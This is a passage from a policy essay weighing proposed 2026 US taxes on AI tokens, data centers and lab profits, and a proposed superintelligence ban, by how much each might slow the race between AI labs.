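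An owner of half of every lab would have little reason to care which one won, because its losses on the others would offset its gain on the winner. It might therefore want all of them to slow down together. In Gan's model, that works better than any tax on the prize. But the bill forbids the commission to vote in any way that coordinates competing companies or has that effect. The commission could still ask each company separately for more safety testing, but if it made the same request at three labs, a company might challenge it as coordination.

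### A tax on what AI companies sell

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Casar introduced with Representatives Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee, would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and that companies use to bill their largest customers. The money would be used to create jobs in fields such as housing, child care and elder care. The tax would start at 2 percent of the tokens' value or 3 percent of revenue, whichever raises more, and rise when unemployment passes 5 percent, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The measure of unemployment includes people who have given up looking for work.

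Taxing the higher of two amounts makes the tax harder to avoid. Suppose a lab has $10 billion of revenue but processes tokens worth $20 billion, because it gives many away. It would owe the $400 million tax on tokens, since that is higher than the $300 million tax on revenue. If the lab changed its definition of a token to reduce the tax on tokens, it would still owe at least $300 million.

Casar told the New York Times, in an interview that TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax* reprints in part, that he chose not to tax profits because they "could be related or unrelated to the A.I. itself." He also wanted a tax that would work even if employers dismissed workers before AI companies made any money, as his would. A 3 percent tax on Anthropic's revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 would have come to about $1 billion. The wartime formulas would have taken nothing, because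 the company had an operating loss.

Of the main sponsors, Casar comes closest to welcoming a slowdown. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), he expected critics to say that an AI tax would slow adoption by the big companies that paid it. "This is a feature as much as a bug," he answered, because workers would have more time to adapt. But he was writing about how fast employers adopt AI, not how fast labs develop it, and a lab could lose some customers without slowing its research.

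The tax might even slightly strengthen the incentive to race, because it takes a larger share of profit from a company with thin margins. Suppose a losing lab makes $10 of profit on $40 of revenue and the winner makes $40 on $100. A 3 percent tax on revenue leaves them with $8.80 and $37. It takes 12 percent of the loser's profit and less than 8 percent of the winner's, so winning matters a little more. By Gan's formula, a lab would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the danger by at least 8.5 percent, compared with 8.3 percent without the tax. At a tax rate of 10 percent, the threshold would be 9.3 percent.

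A tax on sales also gives labs a small reason to move computers from serving customers to research. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) make the related criticism that token taxes largely miss the training of new models. Casar's original proposal, in May, would have dealt with this by measuring both tokens and the computing power that companies use to train and run models. The bill he introduced in August kept tokens but replaced computing power with revenue.

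### Taxes on data centers

Wyden's plan targets computing most directly. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would charge operators a percentage of their data centers' revenue and stop them from deducting the whole cost of new equipment immediately. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on data center computing covers training as well as everyday use.

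They also warn that a company could avoid such a tax by building its own data centers, since it would then have no sales to report. For the largest companies, the white paper proposes estimating each data center's minimum receipts as its costs plus a typical profit for the technology industry, and taxing that amount if it is higher than the reported receipts. If a company spent $10 billion running its own data center and the law added 20 percent for profit, it would pay tax on at least $12 billion, regardless of what one division charged another, and its tax would rise with each further dollar it spent on computing.

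The change to write-offs resembles the 1940 dispute, when arms makers delayed new factories because they could not deduct the cost quickly. Today's companies would lose less. Suppose an operator buys $10 billion of equipment. At the 21 percent corporate rate, deducting it all at once saves $2.1 billion in tax. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years, starting immediately, saves about $1.75 billion in present value at a 10 percent annual discount rate. To make up the $350 million after tax, the operator would need to earn about $440 million more from its customers, or 4.4 percent of the equipment's cost.

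With a 3 percent tax on receipts as well, computing might cost 7 or 8 percent more. A lab with a fixed budget could then buy about 7 percent less. In Gan's model, halving a lab's research computing adds about four months to the race, so a 7 percent cut would add less than two weeks. Computing would have to cost roughly six times as much to match the 11 months that a two-thirds tax on the prize adds. Labs might also respond to a higher price by finding ways to train models with less computing power, which would reduce the tax's effect on speed and, as the Tax Policy Center points out, shrink its base.

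The white paper says its proposals "will not end data center development." Wyden wants steady revenue from an industry he expects to keep growing.

Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would end the immediate write-off without adding a new tax. Salinas expects her electricity tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, about a quarter of 1 percent of the white paper's $700 billion forecast for the largest cloud companies' data center spending in 2026. Virginia's lawmakers have gone further than Congress by approving what, according to Faivre and Cen, appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

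### No excess-profits tax

No one in Congress appears to have introduced a true excess-profits tax on AI, although *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a windfall profits tax as option 23.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has come closest to proposing a tax on AI profits. He announced legislation in September for an "AI Horizon Fund" to help workers, which Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes as an effort "to tap tech profits." According to the Tax Foundation, an earlier version of his plan did not specify a tax but suggested taxing the AI industry's profits or revenues, among other options. A tax on all profits would shrink everyone's gains alike, so to shrink the prize for winning the AI race, it would have to exempt roughly what a losing lab earns.

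One reason may be that the best-known labs have little profit to tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia do have large profits, and Ramzanali notes that they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Congress could raise a lot of money just by ending those tax breaks.

Faivre and Cen add a more basic objection. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued that a tax could make people pay for the harm they do to others, so that they do less of it. A tax on pollution works this way because a factory can pay less by polluting less. Faivre and Cen find that excess-profits taxes usually do not work this way, because they depend on how much a company earns and not on how it earns it. If two labs each had $10 billion of excess profit, an 80 percent tax would take $8 billion from each, even if one had tested its model for six months before releasing it and the other had released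 its model untested.

This is a good argument against using a profits tax to make labs more careful in any particular way. The tax could still slow a race, because it reduces the reward for finishing first and doesn't require anyone to measure harm, but labs in a slower race might still be careless.

A tax that did match the expected damage from AI would be very hard to set. Faivre and Cen list catastrophic risk among AI's harms to others and call estimates of it inherently speculative. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by at least a factor of 100. If a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, the tax should be $1 trillion, but if the chance is 1 in 10,000, the tax should be $10 billion.

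Some opponents of the data center taxes would rather tax profits. Leddy quotes the Tax Foundation's view that taxing profits is "better suited to capturing the economic gains from AI" without making the United States less competitive. The foundation favors a profits tax because it expects the tax not to reduce investment, while someone who wants to slow AI would favor one in order to reduce it.

### Moving abroad, and the lead over China

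Critics of the data center proposals say companies would build elsewhere. The Tax Foundation warns that the Warner and Wyden plans may drive AI investment overseas because neither covers data centers outside the United States. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, raises the same concern about blocking data centers, but he also predicts that companies will build them in the United States without subsidies.

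At the proposed rates, the risk that labs would leave is probably small. If operators passed on the whole of a 3 percent tax, Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 would have been about $270 million higher. That is a modest sum for a company of its size, and moving would have its own costs. A much higher tax, such as one that multiplied the price of computing by six, would do more to slow the labs that stayed but would also give labs more reason to leave.

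The sponsors have tried to block some ways of avoiding the taxes. Under the Sanders bill, a foreign company that took over an American AI company would still count as American if the old shareholders kept more than half of it. It would also count if its managers mostly worked in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income was there. A company with substantial business in its new home country would not count as American. Wyden's staff want to tax data centers in space that serve American customers, but have not decided what to do about those in other countries. Neither plan could stop researchers from starting a new lab abroad.

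Foreign models could also replace American ones in the United States. If only American sellers paid a token tax, customers could switch to free models that they run themselves. Under Casar's bill, a company that uses such an "open-weight" model to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax itself, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The authorities would have to show why the company had used the model, which would be difficult if the company had also grown or reorganized.

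Casar rejects the argument that a tax would help China. He writes that he does not want a competition "where Chinese and American workers both end up victims." This is a reasonable answer about jobs but a weaker one about safety, because a Chinese lab that pulled ahead could cause a catastrophe that harmed Americans too.

A country a year ahead in AI could slow down by three months and still be nine months ahead, but a country only two months ahead would fall behind. The taxes in these bills would delay American labs by days or weeks, so competition with China is a poor reason to reject them. A tax heavy enough to delay the labs by a year would put the American lead at risk unless that lead were very long or China imposed a similar tax.

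### The cost to useful AI

A token tax falls on every use of a model, "both productive and wasteful," as the Tax Policy Center puts it. A hospital would pay the same rate on a diagnosis as an advertiser on a slogan. Businesses use AI to make other things, so the cost could also spread through the economy. At 3 percent the damage would be limited, because a customer who now pays $100 would pay at most about $103. But Casar's rate would rise in a recession, when businesses could least afford it, even if the recession had nothing to do with AI. PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, says the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

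Someone worried mainly about the next generation of models has little reason to tax everyday use of the current one. A tax on training alone would address that worry more directly, but the same chips can both train models and run them.

### A government that needs the money

A tax can also give the government a reason to keep the race going. Under the Sanders bill, Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year. If that value were $7 trillion, Congress could spend $350 billion, or about $1,000 for every American. If a slowdown halved the price of AI shares, the payment would fall to about $500. Voters who relied on it might oppose any rule that lowered share prices, including a safety rule.

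The bill cites Alaska's oil fund as a model, but public dividends can fall a long way. Alaskans received $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. A government that chose to slow AI would itself cause the fall in its AI dividends.

The need for cash could make this pressure worse. Under the bill, no payment may require selling the government's shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. A lab that is losing money can hardly pay dividends, so Congress would have to wait or push the companies to earn more.

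Sanders's defenders can reply that the commission would be independent and that its goals would put public safety ahead of profit when the two conflict. The President could remove commissioners only for serious failings, and the fund could not bail out a failing AI company. They can add that a government already gains from the race through ordinary taxes and economic growth, and that as an owner it would at least get a vote. The commission's safeguards are real, but they would not apply to Congress, which would decide how to spend the money and could change the law.

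Casar's plan creates a smaller version of the same interest. All the revenue would go to the jobs program, so if AI sales fell, the program would lose funding unless unemployment had pushed up the tax rate. Congress could reduce this danger by spending AI tax revenue on one-time costs instead of promising it as yearly income.

The labs do not seem to expect these taxes to slow them much. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of models, which is the starting rate in Casar's bill. Sam Altman of OpenAI met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies, though not necessarily half. Neither company told Fortune whether it supported the bills.

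### A tax or a ban

Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of the most prominent AI taxes, evidently think that unemployment and loss of control need different laws. To prevent the most dangerous AI, they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would prohibit AI far beyond human ability and systems that showed certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine described the bill that November in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

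Faivre and Cen explain that the main difference between a tax and a ban is that a tax puts a price on a harmful activity without forbidding it, so a company may treat the tax as a fee and carry on. Suppose training a certain model would be worth $5 billion to one lab and $50 billion to another. A $10 billion tax would stop the first lab but not the second. It would halve the number of models and raise $10 billion, but it would still fail if a single such model could cause a disaster. A ban would stop both labs if the government could enforce it.

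For many harms, a tax's flexibility is an advantage. If two data centers strain the same power grid, it makes sense to let the more valuable one pay the tax and keep running. The argument for a ban is strongest where even a single violation would be unacceptable.

A mistake in defining what a law covers does more harm in a ban than in a tax. Sanders's tax bill covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the Treasury could adjust each year. If that threshold is wrong, some companies pay too much or too little, whereas a badly defined ban may outlaw useful systems or permit dangerous ones, much as the arms embargo of 1935 stopped rifles but not oil. Reason makes the first of these complaints in its headline, that the bill would cover AI that already exists.

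Casar has since proposed a narrower measure, telling Reason that a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. The ban would leave most existing products alone, but its scope would still be hard to define. Labs already use AI in their research, and inspectors would have to decide when help with programming had become self-improvement.

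Taxes are easier to pass and administer. Faivre and Cen point out that the Senate can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome determined opposition. The government already has tax auditors but would have to hire and train people to inspect AI research. Congress gave the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an obvious home for such work, at most $10 million for 2026.

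An AI tax could pay for those inspectors, who might do more to slow the race than the tax itself. Casar's tax would have raised $1 billion from Anthropic in nine months, a hundred times the center's budget, although his bill reserves the money for jobs.

A heavy tax on the prize could also make a ban easier to enforce. Suppose a lab could win $30 billion by secretly breaking the limit, with an even chance of getting caught and paying a $40 billion fine. On average, it would gain $10 billion by cheating. If a two-thirds tax cut the prize to $10 billion, the lab would lose $10 billion on average. The government could get the same result by raising the fine to $80 billion, but only if the lab could pay that much.
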